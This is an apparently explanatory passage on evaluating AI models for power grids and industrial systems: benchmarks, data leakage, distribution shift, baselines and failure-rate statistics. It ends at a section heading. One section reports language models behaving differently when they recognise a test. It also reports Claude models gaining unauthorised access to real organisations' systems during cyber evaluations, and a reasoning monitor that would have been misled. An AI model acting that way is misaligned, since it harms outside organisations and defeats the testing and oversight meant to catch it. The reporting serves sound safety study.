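In *PowerBench*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on 300 questions about grid equipment. Real operating records are confidential, so they generated two years of synthetic hourly readings from 761 devices, along with 24,939 synthetic documents, including inspection and fault reports. The models could search and read these files and run calculations, with at most 50 tool calls and five minutes per question.

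Some questions are about what happened to a device after an inspection. If the inspection report mentions unusual heat, for example, the model has to find the device, choose the right measurements and calculate when they first passed a limit. Other questions require the model to reapply a fault rule under the operating conditions described in a fault report. The hardest require it to compare several devices and pick out those furthest from normal. An answer counts as correct only if every part is right.

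| Model | After an inspection | Applying rules | Comparing devices | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.0% | 88.9% | 48.7% | 74.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 80.0% | 96.7% | 13.3% | 63.3% |
| Doubao-Seed-Evolving | 86.7% | 91.1% | 0.0% | 59.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 48.3% | 85.6% | 2.7% | 45.5% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |

Doubao-Seed-Evolving scored highest on inspection questions but did not get a single comparison fully right. A utility that tried it only on individual devices would not have discovered this.

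Wang and colleagues attribute many of the failed comparisons to poor reasoning, because models such as Kimi-K3 used their tools reliably and found much of the evidence. Missing evidence probably contributed too, since Kimi-K3 obtained only 68% of the content it needed for comparisons, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol obtained 81%. But GLM-5.3 obtained slightly less than Kimi-K3 and still answered five times as many comparisons correctly, so access to evidence cannot fully explain the models' results.

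The scores compare language models with each other, not with engineers or conventional software. Newer models may do better. Wang and colleagues caution that the results do not show how accurate a model would be at any particular utility.

### The Aachen intrusion detection test

Some vendors promote language models as a way to avoid tuning intrusion detectors by hand. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* reports that researchers at RWTH Aachen University tried this without success on SWaT, the water treatment testbed.

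The original paper, *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS* (Lenz, Raab and colleagues, 2026), supports this account but describes only a small exploratory test. The researchers wanted a single detector that could monitor both network traffic and the physical process without settings that require expert knowledge. Monitoring all of SWaT required more than the 96 gigabytes of graphics memory on their computer. When they monitored the stages separately, near-constant alarms hid the attacks in every stage except Process 5, where readings vary relatively little. They also could not tell why the model had raised any particular alarm.

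Lenz and colleagues do not name the language model or give its detection scores. The memory problem may be specific to their setup, because memory use depends on the model and on how much data it receives at once. The constant alarms are more informative because several narrow detectors had the same problem on SWaT, and broad training did not obviously solve it. Simple limits on each signal raised far fewer false alarms.

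Other researchers give the language model a smaller role. Kong and Youssef (2026), in *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, convert each exchange of network messages into a short string. An off-the-shelf model labels the string normal or critical and writes a brief record for an analyst to review. In *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs* (2026), the language model examines SWaT data only when simpler rules cannot reach a decision. Both designs give the model less data to process, but their accuracy still depends on whether the model can recognise an attack in the data it receives.

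### What counts as unfamiliar

LUMINA's training loads went up to 1.01 times normal, so a load of 1.2 times normal was clearly outside its range. Nobody can define such a range for a language model trained on much of the internet. A utility usually cannot find out whether the training text included the manual for one of its relays or a report of a similar fault in another country.

A language model's training text may also include the test questions, which is a form of data leakage. Researchers have published papers about SWaT for years, so a model may have trained on descriptions of its attacks. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by generating new records, but they plan to publish the full dataset, and future models could train on it.

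A familiar subject can also lead a model to the wrong answer. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested models on 544 questions chosen to be easy for people. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model had solved the well-known version of an altered puzzle or accepted a false premise. A model could make the same mistake with a plant procedure that reverses the usual order of two valves, even if it has trained on thousands of ordinary procedures.

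A language model's tools can also change. All the models in PowerBench had the same five tools, but 81% of Qwen3.8-Max's tool calls failed on the rule questions, compared with 19% of GLM-5.3's. Qwen3.8-Max found 91% of the sources it needed but obtained only 41% of the required content. A utility that replaces its simulation software may therefore get different results from the same language model.

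The supplier can change the model as well. Before Kelly and colleagues began their final tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash was retired and requests for it went to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A utility whose requests were redirected this way would be using a model it had never tested.

### A task repeated every day

Kelly and colleagues grouped their questions into 136 families of four. The questions in a family test the same skill but differ in names, layout or other details. They ran every question six times on each of 18 models. The five best models were right on 96–98% of single tries. The researchers then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total. The same five models averaged 86% on this stricter measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

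If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all 16 would be right 61% of the time. The measured average is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, the most consistent model, was almost always either right on every try at a question or wrong on every try. Across all 18 models, about half of the failures on the stricter measure were persistent errors of this kind, and the other half were intermittent.

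Suppose a utility uses a model to summarise the overnight alarms each morning, and 97% of the summaries are correct. If the errors are random, the chance of 30 correct summaries in a row is

0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.40

and about 11 summaries a year will be wrong. If the model instead always misreads one kind of alarm, a single test containing that alarm would reveal the problem, but any number of tests without it would not.

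Alarms differ from night to night, so summarizing them is more like answering a new version of a question than answering the same one again. Among the 12 best models, 61–85% of the four-question families with any error had errors on only one question. A model's success on last week's alarms is therefore limited evidence that it will handle slightly different ones.

Asking a second model to check the first may help less than expected. In one family of questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, which accounted for 78 of the 89 wrong answers. Most wrong answers also came without a warning. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their failures, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%.

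These error rates probably overstate the problem for everyday work, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. Visual mistakes accounted for 73% of wrong answers. On the stricter measure, the nine best models scored 83–97% on text questions and 64–89% on questions with images, which gives more reason to trust a model with a written alarm log than with a photograph of a gauge. Individual human testers answered 91% of the original questions in the final set correctly, although they did not have to repeat them or answer the other versions.

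A model's settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Many models let users choose how much reasoning the model does before answering, and less reasoning costs less. When Kelly and colleagues reduced this setting from high to low for Gemini 4 Carbon, its strict score on mathematical and rule-following questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. The effect of an upgrade can also depend on this setting. At the highest setting tested, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% and the older GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4%. At the low setting, the newer model scored 74.3% and the older one 80.9%, though this difference could be due to chance.

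### Mistaking a test for reality, and reality for a test

A language model may detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. If it acts more cautiously than it would in a real control room, the test overstates its safety. Realistic test data alone may not prevent this, because the instructions or the software can also reveal that it is a test.

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model, with extra safeguards in Fable, the version open to all users. Anthropic's safety report on Mythos 5.2 includes a measure of test recognition, which *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines in detail. An AI judge scored simulated audits using evidence from the model's internal activity. In 43% of the audits, the model appeared to treat the situation as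 a test and to let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier Claude models.

The essay's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, operators cannot correct a test result for the effect.

A model can also treat a real system as a simulation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic added a fourth incident in a fuller assessment in September. In all four, the model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

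Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the real internet as simulated. It later concluded that their reasoning was biased towards this view despite considerable evidence against it. To test this, the researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original record and edited the evidence. Stronger signs that the systems were real made little difference to its actions, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

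Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly identified its target as a real company but wrongly treated the attack as allowed by the exercise. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to real systems. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed the problem, partly because none had combined mixed signs of whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

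The conditions were unusual because the models had instructions to carry out a cyberattack and ran without the normal safeguards. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and it searched about 481 million records without finding another incident of similar severity. However, a test can affect outsiders even without a configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened internet controls and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work.

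A grid agent could similarly confuse a simulator with live equipment if it used the same commands for both. Telling it which one it is connected to would be a weak safeguard. Anthropic believes that properly isolating the test environments would have prevented its four incidents, and a utility can likewise withhold the access an agent would need to operate real switches. Monitoring the agent's written reasoning is less dependable. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

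### Could broad knowledge help in an unfamiliar emergency?

A language model might handle an event that a narrow model cannot. The European grid's own records contained nothing like the Iberian blackout, but a language model may have trained on textbooks about high voltage and reports from other grids. Training on similarly broad data probably helped AI weather models forecast Dubai's record rain.

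PowerBench offers limited support for this argument. General-purpose models answered up to 97% of the rule questions correctly, using newly generated records covering 100 types of device. A detector trained on one plant's sensor readings could not attempt these questions, because they require reading reports. But the dataset supplied the rules, so the questions did not test whether a model could handle an event that no rule covers.

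An agent can also use exact software for the calculations that learned solvers get wrong. For example, adding a line greatly increased GENCO's error, but an exact power flow program handles the new line correctly if its data are right. The agent still has to choose the right cases and check its proposals. Mylonas and colleagues found that agents differed in whether they wasted checks on duplicates and whether they backed their reports with evidence. A hidden program recalculated whether their results were physically valid, so a well-written report was not enough.

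Following normal practice could make some emergencies worse, as the standard steps for damping oscillations did in the Iberian blackout. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, some models gave the familiar answer to a problem that had been altered. A model that did the same in an emergency like the blackout might recommend those standard steps.

A direct test of the argument would give a language model and a narrow model the same new event and compare both with a simple baseline. PowerBench includes no narrow model, and Lenz and colleagues give no scores for their language model. *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs* compares its combined system with isolation forest, a standard lightweight anomaly detector, but its four attack scenarios are well-known types on a public testbed, so they are a poor test of how a language model would handle something new.

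## Choosing test cases, baselines and measures

A hypothetical electricity utility wants software to predict which equipment will fail. It has monthly records from 2022 to 2025 for 12,000 transformers, switches and cable joints in six districts. About 40 of them fail each month, and crews can inspect 240, or 2%. A fault predictor's score is the share of the next month's failures that occur in the 2% of equipment it ranked riskiest. The utility currently inspects the equipment with the most past repairs. Next year the utility will take over a seventh district, and it has to decide whether to use the predictor there too.

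The utility could test the predictor in six ways.

| Test design | Procedure | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | Train on a random 80% of the records and test on the rest | Poor performance in familiar conditions | Any change in conditions |
| Split by time | Train on records before a certain date and test on later ones | Losses from gradual change | Changes that came after the records end |
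| Group hold-out | Leave out a whole district, season, topology or attack type, then repeat with each of the others | Reliance on details of particular groups | Groups unlike any in the records |
| Graded stress test | Move one condition away from the training range in steps and plot the error | The point where the model becomes worse than the baseline | Other conditions, and combinations of conditions |
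| Test at another site without retraining | Run the finished model on another organisation's records | Reliance on local equipment and data formats | How much local data would help |
| Fine-tuning curve | Fine-tune on growing amounts of data from the new site and test on the same later period each time | How much local data the model needs | Later changes at that site |

### Three splits of the same records

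For the time split, the utility trains the predictor on data from 2022–2024 and tests it on data from 2025. For the district split, it trains the predictor on 2022–2024 data from five districts and tests it on 2025 data from the sixth. It repeats this with each district as the test district and averages the results.

| Split | Predictor | Repair rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 82% | 45% |
| By time | 61% | 44% |
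| By district | 40% | 44% |

If the utility relied on the random split, it would expect the predictor to catch about 15 more failures a month than the rule, and would buy it for all seven districts. The time split reduces the gain to about seven failures a month, which may still justify using the predictor in the six existing districts. The district split suggests the predictor would do worse than the rule in a new district, so the utility should start with the rule there.

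The random split gives such a high score because failures from the same storm end up in both the training and the test data, a problem called data leakage. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) found a similar effect in a model that predicts when programmers will delete lines of software. Of the lines added in one half-year and deleted within a year, 44% disappeared in the 100 largest deletions. The model ranked pairs of lines correctly 83% of the time when the researchers split the data by file, but only 72% when they tested it on a later period. The researchers recommend using several cut-off dates and reporting the spread of scores. Our utility might find scores of 55% for 2023, 64% for 2024 and 61% for 2025.

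Repeating a random split doesn't show whether a model will fail outside its test conditions. In *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026), ten random splits of a ship's fuel records gave almost the same test error, and every model scored about as well in testing as in training. When the researchers split the records by date, the training and test scores of the tree-based models diverged sharply.

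Splitting data by time can also leave the same operating conditions in both the training and test sets. *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection* (Suleiman, Serpoosh and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a detector with a published accuracy of 100%. The data came from a six-metre laboratory pipe carrying air and water at 15 combinations of speeds. The original test used later data than the training set, but every combination of speeds appeared in both. Suleiman and colleagues measured an accuracy of 93.3% with that design. When they held out one combination at a time for testing and stopped giving the detector the flow speeds, accuracy fell to 59.1%. The detector raised false alarms in 34.1% of leak-free cases and missed 10.2% of leaks. Removing the flow speeds accounted for only 3.5 of the 34.2 percentage points lost, so most of the drop came from the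 change in how the data were split.

Holding out a group also leaves less varied training data, which could lower the score by itself. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, separated this effect from that of testing on an unfamiliar group. They kept each trained model fixed and changed only the test set, from machine bearings in the training data to new ones. Our utility can do the same by testing its five-district models on the 2025 failures in their own districts. If the models catch 60% of them, the smaller training set explains only about one of the 21 points between the time split and the district split.

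Leakage can lead developers to choose the wrong model. In a simulation by Vieira and colleagues, no classifier could exceed 90.3% accuracy using only genuine signs of a fault. Logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, beat that limit on bearings from its training data because it had memorised them. On new bearings, a small decision tree did better than logistic regression once there were at least four bearings to train on. Vieira and colleagues also checked 18 papers from 2025 on bearing faults. Eight split their data at random, nine split it by operating condition, and one gave no details.

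Developers have to hold out a group that matches the decision they need to make. *Long Horizon Transformer Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance* (2026) tested a fault predictor on 15 held-out machines out of 72. All nine factories contributed machines to the training set, so the paper draws no conclusion about a tenth factory. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide to such choices, considers it appropriate to include every site in both the training and test sets if the model will serve the same mixture of sites. It adds that holding out each of three centres in turn gives three valuable experiments but not a precise picture of all possible centres. By the same reasoning, our utility has only six experiments on new districts, despite its hundreds of thousands of records.

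With too few groups, the results may be too erratic to use. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) reports 99.9% accuracy on a NASA bearing dataset after a random split of overlapping time windows. Splitting the same data into separate blocks of time gave only 16 blocks, and some test sets lacked entire fault categories. Accuracy then ranged from 0% to 65%, depending on the random seed.

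### Preparing for the seventh district

Even the district split may be too easy a test, because the six districts share sensors, software and maintenance practices, while another company has run the seventh. If that company provides its old records, our utility can run the finished predictor on them without retraining. This could reveal problems that splitting its own data would not, such as temperatures recorded in different units or repairs logged under different categories.

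It can also estimate how much local data the predictor will need. It holds out one of its own districts, fine-tunes the predictor on part of that district's records from before 2025, and tests it on 2025. Averaged over the six districts, the results might be:

| Months of local data | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor's score | 40% | 42% | 49% | 55% | 57% |

The predictor overtakes the rule's 44% between three and six months. The utility could therefore plan to use the rule in the seventh district for the first six months, then test the predictor again. The choice of months also matters, because data from April to September contain no winter failures. More data does not always help. One of the attack detectors discussed earlier got worse when its developers increased the local sample fivefold.

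### Choosing what to change in a stress test

For a graded stress test, engineers list the conditions that affect the equipment or the data and find out how far each could plausibly change. Planning documents already contain much of this information.

| Condition | Possible steps | Where to find the range |
|---|---|---|
| Topology | One, two or three lines out; each planned line added | N-1 list and construction plans |
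| Load | From today's peak to the equipment's limit, in steps of 5% | Long-term demand forecasts and equipment ratings |
| Equipment age | Test on equipment over 20, 30 and 40 years old after training on newer equipment | Asset register |
| Sensor loss | 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of sensors missing | Logs of past communication failures |
| Season | Train on some seasons and test on the others | Operating records |

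The altered cases have to be physically possible. If a transformer's load rose by 30%, for example, its temperature could not stay the same for long. Engineers can calculate the new temperature with a thermal model or use real records from days of high load. Simulated sensor loss should also follow realistic patterns, because one failed radio link can cut off data from every sensor at a substation. For a learned solver, the exact program supplies correct answers to the altered cases, as it did when Jolotia and Pareek varied the lines, the load and the grid.

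Suppose our utility tests sensor loss on the 2025 records. The predictor scores 61% with every sensor working, then 59%, 55%, 47% and 33% at the four steps of sensor loss. The rule doesn't use sensors, so its score stays at 44%. The predictor therefore does worse than the rule once about a third of the sensors are missing, which the utility could not have known from the 61% alone.

If accuracy stays steady as one test condition changes, that is evidence of robustness only to that condition. Suleiman and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to the leak detector's inputs, in both training and testing, and its accuracy on held-out flow conditions stayed between 58.5% and 59.1%. The detector was already failing because of the new flow speeds, but someone who looked only at how little its accuracy changed might have called it robust.

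Conditions also change together. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 100,000 experiments on image classifiers. Combined shifts were usually harder than single ones, but when one shift was much harder than the others, adding the easier ones made little difference. In our example, suppose a storm in late December 2024 knocked out 35% of the sensors and 90 pieces of equipment failed in January. Based on the sensor test, the utility would expect the predictor to catch about 40% of those failures. If it caught only 30%, something else about the storm must have mattered, such as water in the equipment or unusual loads on the remaining lines.

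### Measuring distance from the training data

For a single new case, developers can measure the distance to the most similar training case. For a whole dataset, they can use the energy distance:

D = 2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

Here X and X′ are independent random draws from the training data, Y and Y′ are independent random draws from the new data, and E means the average. The formula compares the average gap between the two datasets with the average gaps within each. Suppose half the training cases have a load of 40% of the equipment's rating and half have 60%, while half the new cases have 80% and half have 100%. The average gap between the datasets is 40 points and the average gap within each is 10, so D = 2 × 40 − 10 − 10 = 60. If the two datasets had the same distribution, D would be zero. If the data include several quantities, developers first have to put them on a common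 scale, or a quantity in volts would outweigh one in kilovolts.

Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, tested how well this distance predicts error. They trained 336 AI models, using seven designs, to calculate the effects of clouds and other small-scale processes inside a climate model. Each was trained on one season in one region and tested on the other seasons. Errors tended to grow with distance, but the correlations were only 0.21 to 0.57 across the regions, seasons, designs and physical processes examined, so distance accounted for at most about a third of the variation in error.

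When predicting radiation, models trained on December–February data did better on March–May than on September–November, although March–May was farther from the training data overall. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues attribute this mainly to the heat radiation that reaches the ground, which depends on temperature and humidity. March–May was closer to December–February in those two quantities. A distance measure is therefore more informative if it gives most weight to the quantities that determine the output, but developers may not know in advance which ones those are.

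Measuring the distance between inputs also cannot reveal a change in what the inputs mean. In our utility's District F, load, equipment age and weather are close to those in the other districts. But a different contractor maintains the equipment and logs several small repairs as one job, so the same entry indicates a higher risk. The predictor catches only 14% of failures there. Similarly, the grid model LUMINA had 17 times the error of the DC approximation on a grid that looked familiar by five measures. Distance is useful for deciding where to test first, but a small distance is not a reason to skip the test.

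### Beyond the average score

When our utility holds out each district in turn, the average score of 40% hides large differences:

| District | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | 56% | 52% | 47% | 41% | 30% | 14% |
| Repair rule | 47% | 46% | 45% | 44% | 43% | 39% |

The predictor does better than the rule in three districts and worse in three, but its largest loss is 25 points and its largest gain is nine. If the utility cannot tell whether the seventh district will resemble district A or district F, the worst result deserves more weight than the average.

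For a forecast or a learned solver, developers can report the 95th and 99th percentiles of the error alongside the mean and the maximum. The maximum tends to rise as the number of cases grows, so two maximums are comparable only if the tests are about the same size. Percentiles depend less on test size, but even the 99th percentile doesn't show how large the errors are in the worst 1% of cases, which could include every emergency.

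Some groups are difficult for any model, so Stanley-Clamp and colleagues divide a model's error under new conditions by the error of the same design trained on those conditions. Suppose the predictor misses 86% of failures in District F when trained elsewhere and 45% when trained on earlier records from District F. The ratio is 1.9, so much of the error comes from the shift, and local data should help. If the predictor still missed 80% after local training, the ratio would be about 1.1, and the utility would need better sensors or a different method.

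The score should also reflect the result of the whole task. Catching seven more transformer failures a month is worth little if those transformers serve only a dozen homes each and the method misses one serving a hospital that the rule would have caught. The utility could count the hours of lost supply that each method would prevent. For a learned solver, testers could run its answer through an exact program and count the overloaded lines and voltage violations. GridSFM's cost error barely changed after a line was added, even though real generators could no longer follow its answers.

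A more accurate detector can still make more of the errors that operators care about. Among the leak detectors that Suleiman and colleagues compared, the original design was slightly more accurate than a neural network, at 59.1% against 58.4%. But the neural network missed fewer leaks and raised false alarms in only 16.4% of leak-free cases, compared with 34.1% for the original design. The accuracy figure also counted it as an error when a detector confused one hole with two. An operator who only needs to know whether to shut a valve would prefer the neural network.

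As with attack detectors, test data should contain events at their natural frequency, or developers should convert the results to that frequency. In our utility's records, a program that never predicted a failure would be right 99.7% of the time. At the natural frequency, the predictor catches about 24 of the month's 40 failures with 240 inspections, so one inspection in ten finds equipment about to fail.

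Finally, developers can test whether the model signals low confidence when it is wrong. They choose a confidence threshold on ordinary data, then count the errors made with confidence above it under each shift. For a fault predictor, they can also compare predicted and actual totals. If the predicted risks in District F add up to 25 failures for 2025 and 80 occur, the model underestimated the risk and its outputs gave no warning. Some methods estimate a model's accuracy on new data without labels, but they mostly rely on the model's own outputs, and *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) points out that this becomes less reliable under distribution shift. Developers therefore need to test any warning system under the same shifts.

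### Baselines on the same cases

Our utility's predictor scores 40%, which looks acceptable on its own, but the repair rule scores 44% on the same failures. A baseline should be something the organisation could use instead, such as its present practice, a physical formula, or last week's demand. It should have the same information as the model and be tuned with comparable effort. The repair rule will be available in the seventh district only if a usable repair log exists there, so the utility has to check for one.

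A model that performs poorly in all conditions can look robust if developers measure only how much its score changes when conditions shift. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how road users will move, therefore reports two scores for each model. One compares the model with a naive baseline under the shifted conditions, and the other compares it with its own performance without the shift.

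The seasonal tests by Stanley-Clamp and colleagues included a simple physical model of sunlight and heat radiation with 38 adjustable numbers. Its error grew less between seasons than that of any AI model, but it was the least accurate in the season it was trained on. A design with separate neural networks for clear and cloudy skies fell between the physical model and the other AI models. It was more accurate than the physical model in the training season, and it lost less accuracy in new seasons than the other AI models did. The physical baseline gave the researchers more reason to try this design.

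Many researchers still omit such comparisons. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) surveyed tests of probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to estimate whether its answers are reliable. Of the papers, 54% tested only one type of shift and 61% left out strong baselines that learn from labelled examples.

### Whether one test predicts another

Nobody can test every possible change, so it would help if good results under one shift implied good results under others. Early evidence was encouraging, because models that scored higher on ordinary data usually scored higher on shifted data too. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of models, mostly image classifiers, and plotted each one's accuracy on ordinary data against its accuracy on shifted data. For nine of the ten pairs of datasets in their main summary,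 a straight line accounted for at least 94% of the variation, after a standard rescaling of both axes.

Such a line helps developers choose between models, but every model on it may still lose a lot of accuracy. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) presents ten datasets with real shifts, such as tissue samples from a new hospital and photographs from new wildlife cameras. Models with standard training did substantially worse under the shift on all ten. The researchers deliberately chose datasets where performance dropped and left out several where it did not, so the result does not show that every real shift is harmful.

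Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. In one WILDS dataset, models that detected tumours with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals were between about 50% (no better than guessing) and 95% accurate at a new one. D'Amour and colleagues found the same kind of underspecification with pixelated images.

Later work helps explain when the pattern fails. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) distinguishes between inputs from a region the training data did not cover and changes to a misleading correlation in the training data. The repair log in District F is an example of such a correlation. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) that noisy data and irrelevant inputs can reverse the pattern, so that models with better ordinary scores do worse under the shift. A model that fits the other districts' repair logs more closely might likewise score higher in those districts and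 lower in District F.

The choice of test data may also partly explain the strong correlations. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard benchmarks for groups of cases where models with higher ordinary accuracy tended to have lower accuracy under the shift. Some of these groups made up more than half of the shifted test set. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* concludes that most leading benchmarks do not change the misleading correlations in the data in a way that would harm a model, so these benchmarks cannot show whether a model relies on those correlations.

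Evidence is mixed on whether success on one shift carries over to another. Jeon and colleagues compared 26 methods, including special training techniques and general-purpose vision models, and found that a method that helped with one shift tended to help with others. But Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, found no consistent pattern in language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They tested each model on seven shifted test sets during fine-tuning and removed the effect of its score on unshifted data. Whether the adjusted scores on two shifted sets rose and fell together depended on the model. One model scored 86.0% on one shifted set and 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%.

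These results are compatible, because part of the agreement across shifts may come from some models being better in general. Once Boglioni and colleagues removed that influence, success on one test did little to predict success on the others. None of this work used infrastructure data, but grid models are similarly uneven. GENCO, for example, handled twenty missing lines well but twelve lengthened lines badly.

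*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) changed in steps how labels were distributed across data sources. A model's accuracy on its worst group closely followed the size of the change, but its ordinary score predicted that accuracy poorly across five training runs. This is a reason for an infrastructure operator to stress-test a model against the particular change the operator expects, rather than rely on a general claim that the model is robust.

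### Seasons as a stand-in for a changed climate

Testers have no data from a change that is decades away, but they may be able to use a recorded change that resembles it. Climate scientists already do this with seasonal changes. For example, if a climate model misrepresents how snow cover responds to spring warming, they have less reason to trust its long-term projections of snow.

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues tested whether this reasoning also works for AI models. They took 200 neural network designs that estimate monthly rainfall from air temperature, moisture and a measure of atmospheric pressure, trained each on the cooler season and tested it on the warmer one. They also trained each design on all months of 1979–1988 and tested it on 2019–2025. In three of four regions, designs with lower errors in the warmer season also had lower errors in the later climate, and the relationship was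 statistically significant.

In the remaining region, the climate shift affected the designs too similarly to rank them, so the correlation was unreliable. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues suggest checking for this in advance by comparing each design's test error with its training error. But this check needs test data from the later climate, which exist for 2019–2025 but not for 2060. The result also comes from small networks with three inputs, and it can be used to predict which designs will do better but not how large their errors will be. *Beyond In-Distribution Skill*, a poster on the same project by Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and Posner, reports that the seasonal shift is larger than the climate shift, and that models with higher ordinary accuracy lose accuracy faster between seasons.

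Our utility could train its predictor on data from October to April and test it on data from May to September. This would be a reasonable way to choose between predictor designs for hotter summers, since heat damages insulation by the same process in any year. The test would not show how well the predictor works when households buy air conditioners, because that changes how demand depends on temperature.

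### When the test shift is artificial

A common objection to stress tests, which the evidence partly supports, is that invented shifts may not resemble real ones. Koh and colleagues cite work in which image classifiers withstood artificial corruption but not the differences between real datasets. One training method improved results on a standard image dataset but consistently worsened them on real satellite images. The survey of probes also found that claims of robustness often came from synthetic tests.

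This is a good reason to use recorded changes wherever they exist. A utility's records cover different seasons and districts, equipment replacements and sudden events. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends looking for natural interventions such as a pandemic, and the French lockdown of 2020 provided one for demand forecasts. Kus and colleagues held out attack types, which also uses real records from a testbed instead of invented ones. Tests can also vary place instead of time. In *Spatial Generalization Tests for Machine Learning-based Weather Models*, Höver, Klöwer and colleagues (2026) found that current AI models and AI–physics hybrids failed such tests, producing physically unrealistic results. They infer that the models had probably learned relationships tied to particular locations instead of general physics.

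The objection that artificial tests may be unrealistic is weaker for power grids and water networks than for images. Random noise added to a photograph may not resemble anything a camera would record, but an extra power line in a simulator follows the same equations as a real one. How people and equipment respond is more uncertain, so artificial tests of household behaviour or equipment ageing deserve less trust than those of network topology.

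If a predictor fails when 30% of its sensors are missing in a realistic pattern, the utility has found a weakness, even if that exact pattern never occurs, whereas a pass shows only that the predictor can handle that pattern. The utility can check an artificial test against a real example when one exists. For the December storm, the artificial test predicted a score of about 40% and the real score was 30%, so the utility should add load and moisture to its next stress test.

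## Searching for rare failures and counting how many tests are enough

Our utility's fault predictor misses failures every month, so a year of records is enough to measure its error rate. A controller that could black out a city has to fail far less often, so a test of ordinary length may end without a failure even if the controller is too dangerous to use.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails each test independently with probability p. The chance that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n passes, testers set this chance to 5%:

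(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if n tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. A rate below 10⁻⁹, which safety standards require of critical subsystems, would take three billion.

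The same reasoning gives a limit when some tests fail, provided that testers fix the number of tests in advance.

| Failures found | Upper limit on the failure rate | Tests needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 78,000 |

Testers who allow no failures can reject a good model. A model that fails once in 100,000 cases is ten times better than required, but it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 tests. If testers plan 47,000 tests and allow one failure, the chance of rejecting it falls to 8%. Repeating the whole test until the model passes is unfair because a model that fails exactly once in 10,000 cases has a 5% chance of passing 30,000 tests by luck, and a 51% chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

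The limit also applies only to the conditions that supplied the tests. Thirty thousand cases from mild spring days don't show how often the system would fail in a heatwave. The cases may also not be independent. A grid agent that acts every five minutes makes 30,000 decisions in 104 days, but if only one decision a day counts as an independent test, the testing takes 82 years. A simulator can supply the cases much faster, but then the limit applies to the simulated grid, and the failure rate on the real grid may differ because of the simulation gap.

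### 275 million miles

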